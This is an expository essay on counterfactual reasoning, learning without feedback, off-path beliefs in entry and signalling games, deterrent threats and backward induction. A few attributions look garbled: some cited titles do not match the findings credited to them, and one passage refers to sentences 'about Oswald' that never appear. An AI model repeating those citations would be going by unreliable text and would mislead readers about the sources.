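Outside the laboratory, people often learn from a single event by thinking about how they could have avoided it. The psychologists Neal Roese and Kai Epstude proposed a functional theory, which holds that such thoughts help people do better next time. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* (2016) describes two ways this can happen. In the content-specific pathway, the thought supplies the plan. A runner who thinks "if only I had trained harder, I would have won" may decide to train harder. In the content-neutral pathway, the thought increases her motivation or makes her consider more alternatives, and she may improve by doing something different.

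*A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* describes an experiment on the content-specific pathway. Participants read about a minor mishap, such as spilling milk. They then either read a counterfactual such as "I could have been more careful" or judged how often such things happened to them. Finally, they answered yes or no to a statement of intention such as "In the future I will be more careful". They answered faster after reading the counterfactual. This fits the theory, but the counterfactual and the statement share several words, which could account for part of the difference. A quick "yes" is also weak evidence that someone will be more careful in the future.

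The runner's intention to train harder is useful only to the extent that she is right that more training would have helped. She did not observe what would have happened if she had trained harder. If she lost because she started too fast, more training may not help, and another defeat may convince her that she needs to train even harder.

A true counterfactual can also mislead. A roulette player who sees the ball land on 17 knows that she would have won by betting on it, but this forgone payoff gives her no reason to bet on 17 next time. *For Better and For Worse* reports that frequent gamblers justify continuing to gamble by thinking about both how things could have gone better and how they could have gone worse. "If only I had picked 17" makes a win seem close, and "at least I didn't bet everything" makes the loss seem small.

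According to *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* (2025), "if only" thoughts about how one could have done better may improve later behaviour, but they can also cause regret, guilt and self-blame. These feelings may be worth enduring if the thought leads to a plan. In rumination, a person keeps returning to the same event without deciding what to do differently, so she feels bad repeatedly and gains nothing. A 2017 meta-analysis by Broomhall and colleagues, covering about 13,000 people, found a correlation of 0.26 between "if only" thoughts and symptoms of depression. The correlation does not show which causes the other, since depressed people may dwell more on their mistakes.

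### Payoffs that nobody observes

People who see only the payoffs of the options they choose correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, because they stop choosing options that seem worse than the alternatives. Suppose your usual restaurant is always worth 5 to you, and a new one is worth 2 on half of its evenings and 12 on the others, for an average of 7. You try the new one once. If you get a bad evening, you think it is worth 2, so you never go back and never learn that it is better on average. If you get a good evening, you think it is worth 12, so you go back and soon learn that it is worth about 7. If a friend told you about every evening there, including those you missed, you would correct either mistake.

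*Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* (2025) reanalyses experiments with partial feedback in which participants learned to choose between a good option, with a 75% chance of a reward, and a bad one, with a 25% chance. Someone who soon settles on the good option might try the bad one only twice. There is a 56% chance that she gets no reward either time, and she could easily conclude that the bad option never gives one. The study finds that uncertainty about poorly sampled options affects people's choices even when they can no longer learn anything from them.

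Researchers who model these experiments have to decide what to substitute for a payoff the learner did not see. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) describes several solutions. Some models use the learner's current estimate of the option, while the paper's own models use the last payoff she saw. Neither substitute adds new information about the option. If the learner thinks the new restaurant is worth 2 and records an imaginary visit worth 2, her estimate stays at 2 no matter how many visits she imagines.

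Hart and Mas-Colell offer a better method for a player who sees only her own payoffs. To estimate what paper would have earned in place of rock, she takes her payoffs from the rounds in which she played paper and scales them up to make up for how rarely she played it. If she plays rock with probability 1/2 and paper with probability 1/10, each payoff from paper counts five times. But she has to keep playing paper occasionally, because otherwise she has no payoffs to scale up.

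Maya has never asked her manager for anything, so she has no payoffs of her own to scale up. If she is wrong about what he would say, she will never find out by keeping quiet. Players in games can likewise keep making their best moves indefinitely while holding mistaken beliefs of this kind about one another.

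## Threats and untested beliefs about other players' responses

Nadia owns the only café on a street, and Leo is deciding whether to open another. If he does, Nadia can accommodate him by sharing the customers, or fight him by cutting her prices until both lose money.

| What happens | Leo gets | Nadia gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leo stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Leo enters and Nadia accommodates him | 2 | 2 |
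| Leo enters and Nadia fights him | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists call this an entry game, with Leo as the entrant and Nadia as the incumbent. If Leo's credence that Nadia would fight is q, entering is worth 2(1 − q) to him. Staying out is worth 1, which is more than entering is worth if q is above 1/2. For example, if q is 0.6, entering is worth 0.8, so Leo stays out.

He may be making a mistake. Once he opened his café, Nadia would do better by accommodating him, and if she did, he would earn 2. But while he stays out, he doesn't learn how she would respond. He gets the 1 he expected, keeps his belief, and stays out again the next year.

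A player's strategy includes a plan for every situation that might come up. The entry game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. In one, Leo enters and Nadia accommodates him. In the other, Leo stays out and Nadia plans to fight if he enters. The second is an equilibrium because Nadia's plan only has to be a best response to Leo's staying out. When he stays out, she gets 5 whatever she planned to do if he entered, however much carrying out that plan would have hurt her.

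### Ruling out unreasonable plans and beliefs

In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed that players' plans should also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is, roughly, the rest of a game from a point where the players know everything that has happened so far. After Leo enters, Nadia gets 2 if she accommodates him and 0 if she fights, so a plan to fight fails Selten's test. Backward induction, which here means working back from Nadia's choice to Leo's, gives the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which Leo enters and Nadia accommodates him.

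Selten later decided that this test was too weak. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he admits that he had used the word "perfect" too soon and introduces a stricter concept, in which any player might make any move by mistake with a very small probability. If there is one chance in a million that Leo opens a café by accident, planning to fight lowers Nadia's average payoff by two millionths, so accommodating him is her only best plan.

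Subgame perfection does not help when a player does not know exactly what has happened, because no subgame starts at such a point. Suppose Nadia cannot tell whether Leo is well funded or short of money, and thinks the two equally likely. If he is short of money, a price war would soon drive him out, and fighting would give her a payoff of 3. If he is well funded, fighting would give her 0. Accommodating him would give her 2 either way, and Leo's payoffs are the same as before. This is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and another tries to infer it from the first player's actions.

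Let p be Nadia's credence, after Leo enters, that he is short of money. Fighting is worth 3p to her, so she should fight if p is above 2/3.

| Nadia's credence that an entrant is short of money | Value of fighting | Value of accommodating | Her response | Leo's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 2 | Fight | Stay out |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Accommodate | Enter |

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, include such beliefs in the definition of equilibrium. Players need a belief about what has happened at every point where they might have to choose, and each choice must be the best one given that belief. Bayes' rule normally supplies it:

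p = P(Leo is short of money and enters) / P(Leo enters)

But if Leo would stay out whether or not he had money, this is zero divided by zero. Nadia's decision point is then off-path, meaning play does not reach it if everyone acts as expected.

Kreps and Wilson solve this by giving every move a tiny probability, applying Bayes' rule, and letting these probabilities shrink to zero. This hardly restricts what Nadia may believe. If Leo enters by mistake nine times in a million when he is short of money and once in a million when he is well funded, p is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 as both chances shrink in proportion. If the two chances are swapped, p is 0.1. So in one sequential equilibrium, Nadia would fight and Leo stays out. In another, Leo enters whether or not he has money, p is 0.5, and Nadia accommodates him.

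Bonanno (2015) complains in his game theory textbook that the method relies on a mathematical condition whose meaning is unclear. He prefers to start from a theory of belief revision, which deals with how people should change their beliefs when they learn something they had ruled out. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, found that the beliefs the method allows can fit badly with the rest of the equilibrium. In their example, a player's belief makes sense only if two other players may both have departed from their strategies. One of the two has yet to move, and the equilibrium assumes he will follow his strategy.

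### Requiring a plan to suit every reasonable belief

Nadia's credence of 0.9 keeps Leo out, but nothing supports it over 0.1. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) argues that this lack of support is a serious defect in sequential equilibrium. Game theorists often think of an equilibrium as a convention that people have good reason to follow once it exists. A belief about a situation that never occurs has no such support, since nobody acts on it or sees it confirmed.

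In Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium, a player's plan for an off-path point must be best under every belief that is consistent with the players' strategies. A belief is consistent if it explains how play reached that point without assuming any unnecessary departures from those strategies. Suppose Nadia expects Leo to stay out and he enters. He might be someone who would enter when short of money, or someone who would enter when well funded. Either possibility is enough to explain his entry, so Nadia must consider both p = 1 and p = 0. Fighting is best if p is 1 but not if p is 0, so the equilibrium in which she deters him is ruled out. The equilibrium in which he enters remains because nothing in it surprises her.

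Milchtaich proves that a set of strategies passes this test exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium under every system of beliefs that Kreps and Wilson's method allows. Their own definition requires only one such system.

A drawback of this stricter test is that some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Suppose staying out is worth 3 to Leo instead of 1. He will certainly stay out, because entering never gives him more than 2. But Nadia still needs a plan, and neither of her options is best under both beliefs. The game therefore has no agnostic equilibrium, even though its outcome is obvious.

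Milchtaich's remedy is to let a solution leave some choices open. Here it would specify that Leo stays out, but not what Nadia would do if he entered. Such a solution always exists, but we may learn very little from it, because leaving every choice open also counts as a solution.

It can still give a definite answer where the usual methods do not. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar is in either a blue box or a yellow box, with equal probability. A seller knows which, and names a price for telling the buyer. The buyer can pay, or refuse and open one box. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a close relative of sequential equilibrium, the seller can earn any amount from nothing to 50 cents. In one such equilibrium, he asks for only 10 cents because the buyer would take any other price as a sign that the money was in the blue box, and would open that box instead of paying.

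Suppose he asked for 30 cents instead. If the buyer paid, she would be 70 cents better off. If she refused, she could pick a box and risk finding it empty, or toss a coin to choose and get 50 cents on average. For every way of refusing, there is a consistent belief under which paying is better, so the solution cannot rule out that she would pay. It therefore cannot explain why the seller would settle for 10 cents. Milchtaich shows that the only definite payoff it can predict for the seller is 50 cents.

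Like sequential equilibrium, the agnostic version ignores whether a surprising move would have made sense for the person who made it. Suppose that Leo, if short of money, would earn only 0.5 by entering even if Nadia accommodated him. He would then do better to stay out whatever she did, so if he enters, she should conclude that he is well funded. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a rule of this type, the intuitive criterion, in 1987. Restricting beliefs in this way can eliminate sequential equilibria, because they need a belief to support them, but it can only add agnostic ones, because they then have to hold under fewer beliefs.

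### Beliefs that fit everything the players see

Another approach is to ask what players would learn from playing the game repeatedly. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) require players to do what is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs must be right about what happens in equilibrium but can be wrong about everything else.

If Leo stays out because he thinks Nadia would fight, when she would in fact accommodate him, they are in a self-confirming equilibrium. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because Leo's best response to Nadia's actual strategy is to enter. But it looks exactly like the Nash equilibrium in which she would fight, and differs only in whether Leo's counterfactual belief is true.

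A patient entrant might test his belief. Suppose Leo can choose again every year, Nadia always responds in the same way, and Leo values each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's. If he enters once, he loses 2q − 1 on average in the first year. But with probability 1 − q he finds out that Nadia accommodates him, and he earns 1 more in every later year than he would by staying out. Those extra earnings are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. He should therefore try entering if

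9(1 − q) > 2q − 1

which is true when q is below 10/11. With his credence of 0.6, Leo should enter at least once. If he can choose only once, he should stay out.

In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) study which false beliefs survive when a game's many players live long and care a lot about the future. They find that play settles on the subgame-perfect outcome in a game as short as the first version of the entry game. Leo's mistake would not last, because new entrants would keep testing it.

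Mistakes can last longer if they concern what would happen after two unexpected moves. In one example, three players decide in turn whether to stop or continue. Whoever stops gets 1 and the others get nothing, but if nobody stops, all three get 2. The third player would continue. The second wrongly thinks the third would stop, so he would stop first. The first player correctly expects this, so she stops immediately. If she experiments by continuing, she only confirms that the second player stops. The second player would discover his mistake if he continued, but he rarely gets a turn and might not use what he learned for years, so he has little reason to experiment.

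### The river and the lightning

Fudenberg and Levine use this idea to explain a law in the code of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon nearly four thousand years ago. A person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the authorities put the accuser to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to depend on people believing that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. If they would believe that, why not just tell them that lightning strikes criminals, and save the expense of witnesses and trials?

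People would not keep believing the lightning story. Young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, and find that lightning struck them no more often than anyone else. The false belief about the river is different because it concerns what would happen to someone who made a false accusation.

Suppose half of those who leap into the river drown, whether or not they are guilty. A player loses 10 by dying, gains 2 by committing a crime, and gains 2 by accusing an innocent enemy instead of the real criminal. A witness who has to accuse someone knows how often the guilty drown but believes that the innocent always survive.

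| The witness accuses | What he expects to get | What he would get on average |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal | −5 | −5 |
| An innocent enemy | −8 | −3 |

The witness therefore tells the truth, although lying would be better for him. Because witnesses tell the truth, a criminal's expected payoff is 2 − 5 = −3, and people who experiment with crime learn that they do better by obeying the law. Crime then becomes rare, so few people are ever witnesses, and those who are have little to gain from testing a false accusation. *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) concludes that the law relies on as much superstition as patient, rational learners could sustain.

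This explanation works only if people are rarely witnesses. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that it would not cover a man who murders his wife and blames a stranger, since he can create his own opportunities to lie. If some crimes happen however strong the deterrent, and people are patient enough, witnesses will eventually try lying and the superstition will collapse. The theory also requires people to start out believing that the river reveals guilt. It shows that such a belief can last among rational people, but not that the belief is why the Babylonians kept the law.

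Players' experiments can also help decide which off-path beliefs are reasonable. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, point out that most rules about these beliefs do not refer to how the players reached an equilibrium. In their model, patient players try every signal they think might improve on their usual one. If entering could benefit Leo only when he was well funded, only well-funded people like him would try it, and incumbents would learn this from experience rather than by reasoning.

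### Giving up on the better option

A person can get stuck with a false belief even when there are no other players. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considers a shop owner who does not know how well her goods would sell at different prices. The only way to find out is to charge each price for a while, which costs money if the price is bad. Rothschild showed that even an owner who perfectly balances this cost against the benefit of learning may settle on the wrong price forever.

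Suppose her usual price earns exactly 5 a day. A new price earns either 10 or nothing each day. A good new price earns 10 on 60% of days, averaging 6, and a bad one earns 10 on 40% of days, averaging 4. She starts with a credence of 1/2 that the new price is good, and she values each day's earnings at 99% of what the same earnings would be worth a day earlier.

Her best policy is to try the new price and give it up once it has had six more bad days than good ones. Each extra bad day multiplies the odds that the new price is good by 0.4/0.6, so after six her credence is about 0.08. Another day at the new price would cost her 0.84 on average, more than she can expect to gain from what she would learn. She then returns to her usual price permanently, because charging it gives her no new evidence about the new one.

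If the new price is better, the probability that she ever reaches this point is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. Being more patient reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If she values each day's earnings at 99.9% of the previous day's, she should wait until there have been 11 more bad days than good ones, and the probability of giving up a good price drops to about 1%.

She has been more careful than someone who visits a new restaurant once and never returns. Her low credence and her decision to stop are both correct given what she has seen. Real people may stop even sooner. Early laboratory studies of such problems, by Robert Meyer and Yong Shi and by Jeffrey Banks and colleagues, found that participants experimented too little.

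### A laboratory test

A worker who thinks that employers in a better-paid industry discriminate against people like her may never apply for a job there, and so never find out whether she is right. Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) give this example in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* and test a game with the same structure.

Senders were either red or blue, and chose whether to go in or stay out. Staying out paid $15. Going in paid a red sender more than $15 whatever the responder did. It paid a blue sender $18 if the responder chose square and $5 if the responder chose triangle, so a blue sender who cared only about average earnings should go in if the probability of a square was above 10/13, or about 77%. Responders could not see the sender's colour, and did best to choose square as long as more than a third of the senders who went in were red.

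Participants played 120 rounds with changing partners, and senders saw a response only if they went in. In one version, a sender's colour changed at random from round to round, so someone who stayed out when blue would still go in when red and see how people responded. In the other version, each sender kept the same colour throughout, so a blue sender who always stayed out would never see a response.

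By the last 20 rounds, responders in both versions were choosing squares more than 95% of the time, so going in was worth over $17 on average to a blue player. Yet 49% of the permanently blue players stayed out in all 20 rounds, as did 33% of the players whose colour changed in all the rounds when they were blue. Over all the choices in those rounds, Fudenberg and Vespa estimate that the two groups' rates of staying out differed by about 18 percentage points.

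The permanently blue players who settled on staying out had observed a median of only 1.5 responses before doing so, compared with 51 for those who settled on going in. They may also have been unlucky in their timing, because responders chose squares only about 80% of the time in the first 20 rounds, which made going in barely worthwhile. Going in became much more attractive later, after these players had settled on staying out.

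A third of the players with changing colours also stayed out despite having plenty of evidence, so false beliefs do not explain everyone who stayed out. Showing such players what they would have earned on average by going in made no difference. Fudenberg and Vespa suggest that some of them disliked the small risk of getting only $5. The difference between the two versions is therefore a better measure of the effect of missing evidence than the full 49%.

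### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Nadia wants Leo to believe that she would fight, so she might tell him that she would. If he believes her, she keeps all her customers and never has to cut her prices. In general, someone who makes a successful deterrent threat doesn't have to carry it out, and so avoids the losses that doing so would have caused.

*Credible Threats* (2025) distinguishes threats as statements from threats as choices. Nadia's statement should not affect Leo's credence much by itself, because she has the same reason to make it whether or not she would fight, so he has to consider what she would choose. The usual objection to her threat is that carrying it out would be irrational. Once Leo has opened his café, she can no longer deter him, and fighting would only reduce her payoff from 2 to 0. If he knows this and expects her to act rationally, he should ignore the threat.

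*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) implies that, in theory, Nadia's threat would not be credible even if she had cafés in many towns and could fight the first few entrants to discourage the rest. In the last town, a chain store has nobody left to discourage, so it has no reason to fight there. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-last town would not discourage the last entrant, and the same argument applies back to the first town. Selten found this conclusion hard to believe as an account of what people would do, and took it as a sign that human reasoning is more limited than the theory assumes. Later work explained how fighting could be worthwhile if entrants were slightly unsure what the store was like, because it could then gain a reputation for toughness.

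Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argues that players should assign a probability to every later choice and then decide as if they were the only player. On this view, Leo needs to estimate how likely Nadia is to fight, and her rationality matters only as evidence about that. She might fight because she loses her temper or cares more about her pride than her profits.

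How much doubt she needs to create depends on how badly a fight would hurt him. With the original payoffs, his credence in a fight has to be above 1/2. Suppose instead that a price war would ruin him, leaving him with −98. Entering is then worth

2(1 − q) − 98q = 2 − 100q

which is less than 1 if q is above 0.01. Leo could be 98% sure that Nadia would not do anything so foolish and still be right to stay out. The objection that a threat is irrational therefore defeats a mild threat more easily than a terrible one, unless its target is almost certain that the other side would act rationally.

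Nadia could also change what would be rational for her. Suppose she signs a contract that obliges her to pay a supplier 3 if she accommodates a competitor. Accommodating Leo would then leave her with −1, so she would do better to fight, which leaves her with 0. If Leo knows about the contract, he stays out, and she never has to pay. The contract gives him a reason to believe that she would fight if he entered, and he can check the contract without entering. But if he does not know about it, he may enter, and both will end up with nothing.

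An observer can't easily tell whether a threat has worked. Leo may never open a café because he believes, rightly or wrongly, that Nadia is ready to fight. He may also prefer to stay out for reasons that have nothing to do with her, as he did when staying out was worth 3. These three cases look the same unless he enters. If he does, Nadia has to choose a response and work out why he did something she was sure he would not do.

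## What an unexpected move would reveal to the other players

Suppose Leo does open a café, to Nadia's surprise. She may respond differently if she decides that he underestimated her than if she decides that he never thinks about money. Before he moves, Leo should therefore consider what his move would lead her to believe about him. Game theorists have mostly studied this problem in games where players take turns and see every earlier move.

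### Reasoning backwards

Ann and Ben play a game with up to three turns. Ann moves first, then Ben, then Ann again, and on each turn the player can stop the game or continue.

| What happens | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 1 | 1 |
| Ann continues and Ben stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both continue and Ann stops on her last turn | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses this game, known as a centipede game, to explain backward induction. On her last turn Ann would stop, because 4 is more than 3. If Ben expects this, he will stop on his turn and get 2 instead of 1. If Ann expects that, she should stop at once and get 1 instead of 0. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if nobody had stopped.

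Ben gets to move only if Ann continues, and the argument implies that a rational Ann never does. If she continues anyway, he may no longer have reason to expect her to act rationally on her last turn.

Let r be Ben's credence, once Ann has continued, that she would continue again. Stopping is worth 2 to him, and continuing is worth 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, so he should continue if r is above 1/2. Ann can plan to continue now and stop on her last turn, which gives her 4 if Ben continues and nothing if he stops. This is worth trying if she thinks the probability that he would continue is above 1/4. So if continuing would make Ben doubt that she is rational, a rational Ann may have good reason to continue, in which case continuing is not a sign of irrationality.

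Several theorists noticed this problem in the 1980s and early 1990s, and *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* groups their differing conclusions. Ken Binmore concluded that the standard models of games were incomplete. Cristina Bicchieri found a problem with assuming that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. Philip Reny argued that in many games, players could not keep a shared belief in one another's rationality at every point they might reach.

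Bicchieri also showed that backward induction requires much less than common knowledge. In her 1993 result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves, each player must be rational, know the game, and know what the next player will know on the next turn. Ben must know that Ann would act rationally on her last turn, and Ann must know that he knows this, but Ben does not have to know what Ann knows about him. So if she surprises him by continuing, he can conclude that she underestimated him and still expect her to stop on her last turn.

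### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's example

In 1995 Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes the type of model he used. Such a model contains a set of possible states of the world, each specifying a strategy for every player. A player cannot always tell which state is actual, but she knows whatever is true in all the states she cannot rule out.

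Aumann calls a player rational at a point in the game unless she knows that another strategy would earn her more from there on. She is substantively rational if she is rational at every point where she might have to move, including points the players never reach. He proved that if it is common knowledge that everyone is substantively rational, they make the moves that backward induction prescribes. The proof covers games in which players see all earlier moves and no player gets equal payoffs from different endings.

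Stalnaker objected to judging Ben's plan by what Ben knows before Ann has surprised him. Halpern turned the objection into an example with five states, and *Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy 2012) works through it. Ann and Ben take turns in the same order as before, but their payoffs are now always equal. They get 2 each if Ann stops on her first turn, 1 each if Ben stops, nothing if Ann stops on her last turn, and 3 each if nobody stops. The backward induction solution is to continue on every turn.

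| State | Ann's first turn | Ben's turn | Ann's last turn | States Ben cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Stop | Continue | 1 |
| 2 | Continue | Stop | Continue | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Continue | Stop | Stop | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | Continue | Continue | Continue | 4 |
| 5 | Continue | Continue | Stop | 5 |

Ann always knows which state is actual. Suppose it is state 1, in which case Ben knows this too. Ann stops at once and they get 2 each, less than the 3 they would have got under backward induction. Has either of them been irrational?

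Ann's first move is rational because she knows that Ben would stop if she continued, and then they would get only 1 each. Her plan for her last turn is also rational. The closest state in which she gets that turn is state 4, where she continues and gets 3 instead of nothing.

The disagreement is about Ben's plan to stop. Aumann judges it by what Ben knows in state 1. Ben knows that Ann would continue on her last turn, so continuing would give him 3 and stopping only 1. His plan is therefore irrational, and Aumann's theorem does not apply to state 1.

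Stalnaker judges the plan by what Ben would know if his turn came. The closest state in which Ben gets a turn is state 2, where everyone's plans from that turn onwards are the same as in state 1. But in state 2 Ben cannot rule out state 3, where Ann would stop on her last turn and leave them both with nothing. Under Aumann's test, the plan fails only if Ben knows of something better, and here he does not. If Ben has credences, stopping is best when his credence that Ann would stop is above 2/3.

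On Stalnaker's view, every plan in state 1 is rational. Both players know that they are in state 1, and each knows that the other knows it. Their rationality is therefore common knowledge, but Ann still stops at once.

Halpern concluded that Aumann and Stalnaker had both proved what they set out to prove. Their results differ because of a condition on how a surprise may change a player's beliefs. Under this condition, Ben must already think possible anything he would think possible about the rest of the game if his turn came. State 1 violates the condition because Ben is certain that Ann would continue on her last turn, but if she continued on her first turn, he would think she might stop on her last. As Pacuit and Roy explain, Halpern proved that common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense leads to backward induction once the condition is added. Aumann's theorem is the special case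 in which a surprise leaves the possibilities Ben considers unchanged.

### What he would gain and what he would think

Ben's beliefs in state 1 may seem inconsistent. He is certain that Ann would continue if she got her last turn, but he would doubt this if she brought that turn closer by continuing. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Stalnaker replies with an example about *Hamlet*. Someone may believe that if Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, nobody would have. If she then learned that Shakespeare was not the author, she would conclude that somebody else wrote it, not that *Hamlet* does not exist.

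Ben can suppose that Ann continues in two ways, which differ as the two sentences about Oswald do. When he supposes it as counterfactual, he keeps his opinion of her and concludes that she would continue again. When he supposes it as actual, he asks what sort of person would have done that, and his opinion of her may fall. If his turn came, he would have seen her continue, so he would have to choose with his revised opinion.

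Ann needs to distinguish two claims when she decides whether to continue. "If I continued, Ben could gain by continuing too" describes what her move would cause if Ben's opinion of her stayed the same. "If I continued, Ben would think me irrational" describes how his opinion would change. If she relied only on the first claim, she would continue, expecting Ben to do the same. He would then stop, and she would get 1 when she could have had 2.

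In state 1, nobody thinks Ann is irrational. Ben holds that opinion only under the supposition that she continues. But Ann believes outright that he would form this opinion if she continued, and that belief is her reason for stopping. Her belief is true because of how Ben is actually disposed to interpret surprises. Stalnaker counts such beliefs among those that deliberation requires, since a player must consider what others believe about the effects of her choices and how their possible moves would change her own beliefs.

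Stalnaker claims only that rationality permits Ben's way of revising his beliefs, and does not recommend it. One might object that Ben's disposition is unreasonable, because the natural explanation for Ann's continuing is that she hopes for 3, in which case she would continue again. But players may treat a surprising move either as an isolated mistake or as a sign of how the other player will move later. Stalnaker writes that the players must decide between these, but that theorists should not.

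### Hypothetical knowledge and dispositions

If players can revise their beliefs after a surprise, a model of the game must describe how they do so. Standard models list what each player knows in each state. But in state 1 Ben knows that his turn will not come, so any material conditional that begins "if my turn comes" is vacuously true.

Dov Samet's *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* adds hypothetical knowledge, which is what a player would know if some hypothesis were true. For example, a model can include whether Ben would know, if Ann continued, that she would continue again. In Samet's models, a state lists only what the players actually do, and the model derives their strategies for points they do not reach from their hypothetical knowledge. Common knowledge of rationality then does not imply backward induction, though Samet describes a further condition that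 guarantees it.

Samet also argued that hypothetical knowledge cannot be reduced to the conditionals philosophers use for counterfactuals. In *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning* (1999), Halpern replied that a function picking out the closest state, like the one that leads from state 1 to state 2, can also represent hypothetical knowledge. If he is right, Samet's theory and the closest-world account differ more in what they treat as basic than in what they can express.

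In *Knowing and Supposing in Games of Perfect Information*, Arló-Costa and Bicchieri (2007) start from the players' dispositions. A player can be disposed to act rationally at a point she never reaches, much as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. They show that in some models of centipede games, the players follow backward induction if and only if every player has this disposition at every point where she might move. These models do not require the players to know that everyone is rational, as Aumann's theorem does, or to hypothesize it together, as in Samet's account.

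This correctly grounds the counterfactual in what Ann is like. Ben's opinion of her does not change whether she would stop on her last turn, but it does affect whether she gets a last turn, so a theory of dispositions has to include how he is disposed to interpret her actions.

### Slips, plans and bad judgement

*Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) separates what a player plans from what she does. Most models treat these as the same, so they cannot represent Ben's belief that Ann meant to stop but continued by mistake. If a model allows for such mistakes, Ben can keep believing that Ann plans well whatever she does, because no move can refute a belief about how she thinks.

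Battigalli and De Vito give backward induction a consistent basis by letting players treat an unexpected move as a slip in carrying out a plan. They assume that, whatever has happened so far, all the players are certain that everyone plans optimally and will follow their plans from then on. The players are also certain that the others think this way, and so on. Battigalli and De Vito prove that the players' plans are then those of backward induction, in games where players see all earlier moves and no relevant payoffs are tied. If Ann continues in the centipede game, Ben assumes that her hand slipped, expects no more slips, and stops.

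In a long game, it becomes hard to believe that every unexpected move is a slip. If Ann slips once in a hundred turns and each slip is independent, the chance of five slips in five turns is one in ten billion. Ben would look for another explanation long before the fifth. The explanations available to him lead to different replies in the two games.

| Ben's explanation of why Ann continued | In the centipede game | In Stalnaker's example |
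|---|---|---|
| She slipped, and will now follow her plan | She would stop, so he stops | She would continue, so he continues |
| She chose well, expecting him to continue | She would stop, so he stops | She would continue, so he continues |
| She chooses against her own interests, and will again | She would continue, so he continues | She would stop, so he stops |

In this game, only the explanation that Ann used bad judgement undermines backward induction. In other games, it matters a great deal whether Ben thinks Ann slipped or had a plan.

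### Looking for a good reason

Forward induction is the policy of explaining a surprising move, if possible, as part of a rational plan. Battigalli and De Vito illustrate it with a game in which Ann can stay at home, which is worth 2 to her and 2 to Ben, or go out. If she goes out, she and Ben each choose between a Chopin concert and a Mozart concert without knowing the other's choice.

| If Ann goes out | Ben chooses Chopin | Ben chooses Mozart |
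|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Chopin | Ann 3, Ben 1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| Ann chooses Mozart | Ann 0, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 3 |

Suppose Ben expects Ann to stay at home, and then learns that she has gone out. He can reason as follows.

1. By going out, she gave up a certain 2.
2. If she planned to hear Mozart, she could get at most 1, so going out would have been irrational.
3. If she planned to hear Chopin, she could get 3, so going out made sense if she expected him to join her.
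4. She is therefore probably on her way to the Chopin concert.
5. He gets 1 by joining her there and nothing by going to hear Mozart alone, so he chooses Chopin.

If Ann expects Ben to reason in this way, she should go out. She does not have to say anything to him, because he can infer enough from the 2 she has given up.

Ben would act differently if he thought Ann had left home by mistake. Suppose he believes that she planned to stay at home because she expected him to choose Mozart, and that she would have gone to hear Mozart too if she had found herself outside. When he learns that she is out, he assumes that she left by mistake and will follow the rest of her plan, so he goes to hear Mozart. If Ann expects this, she is right to stay at home. Both outcomes are subgame perfect, so Selten's test does not rule out either one.

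Ben can also weigh the explanations without settling on one. If y is his credence that Ann has gone to hear Chopin, his expected payoff is y from choosing Chopin and 3(1 − y) from choosing Mozart, so he should choose Chopin if y is above 3/4. Suppose he initially gave a probability of 1 in 100 to her going out to hear Chopin and 1 in 1,000 to her leaving by mistake. After he learns that she is out, y is about 0.91. When an act is deliberate and takes effort, like leaving the house, the rational explanation will often be more likely.

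A player who makes an unexpected move does not always benefit when others find a rational explanation for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann can leave with a payoff of 2, or stay and secretly choose left or right. Right never gives her more than 1, so if she stays, Ben infers that she chose left. His best reply to left gives her nothing. Ann can predict this, so she leaves.

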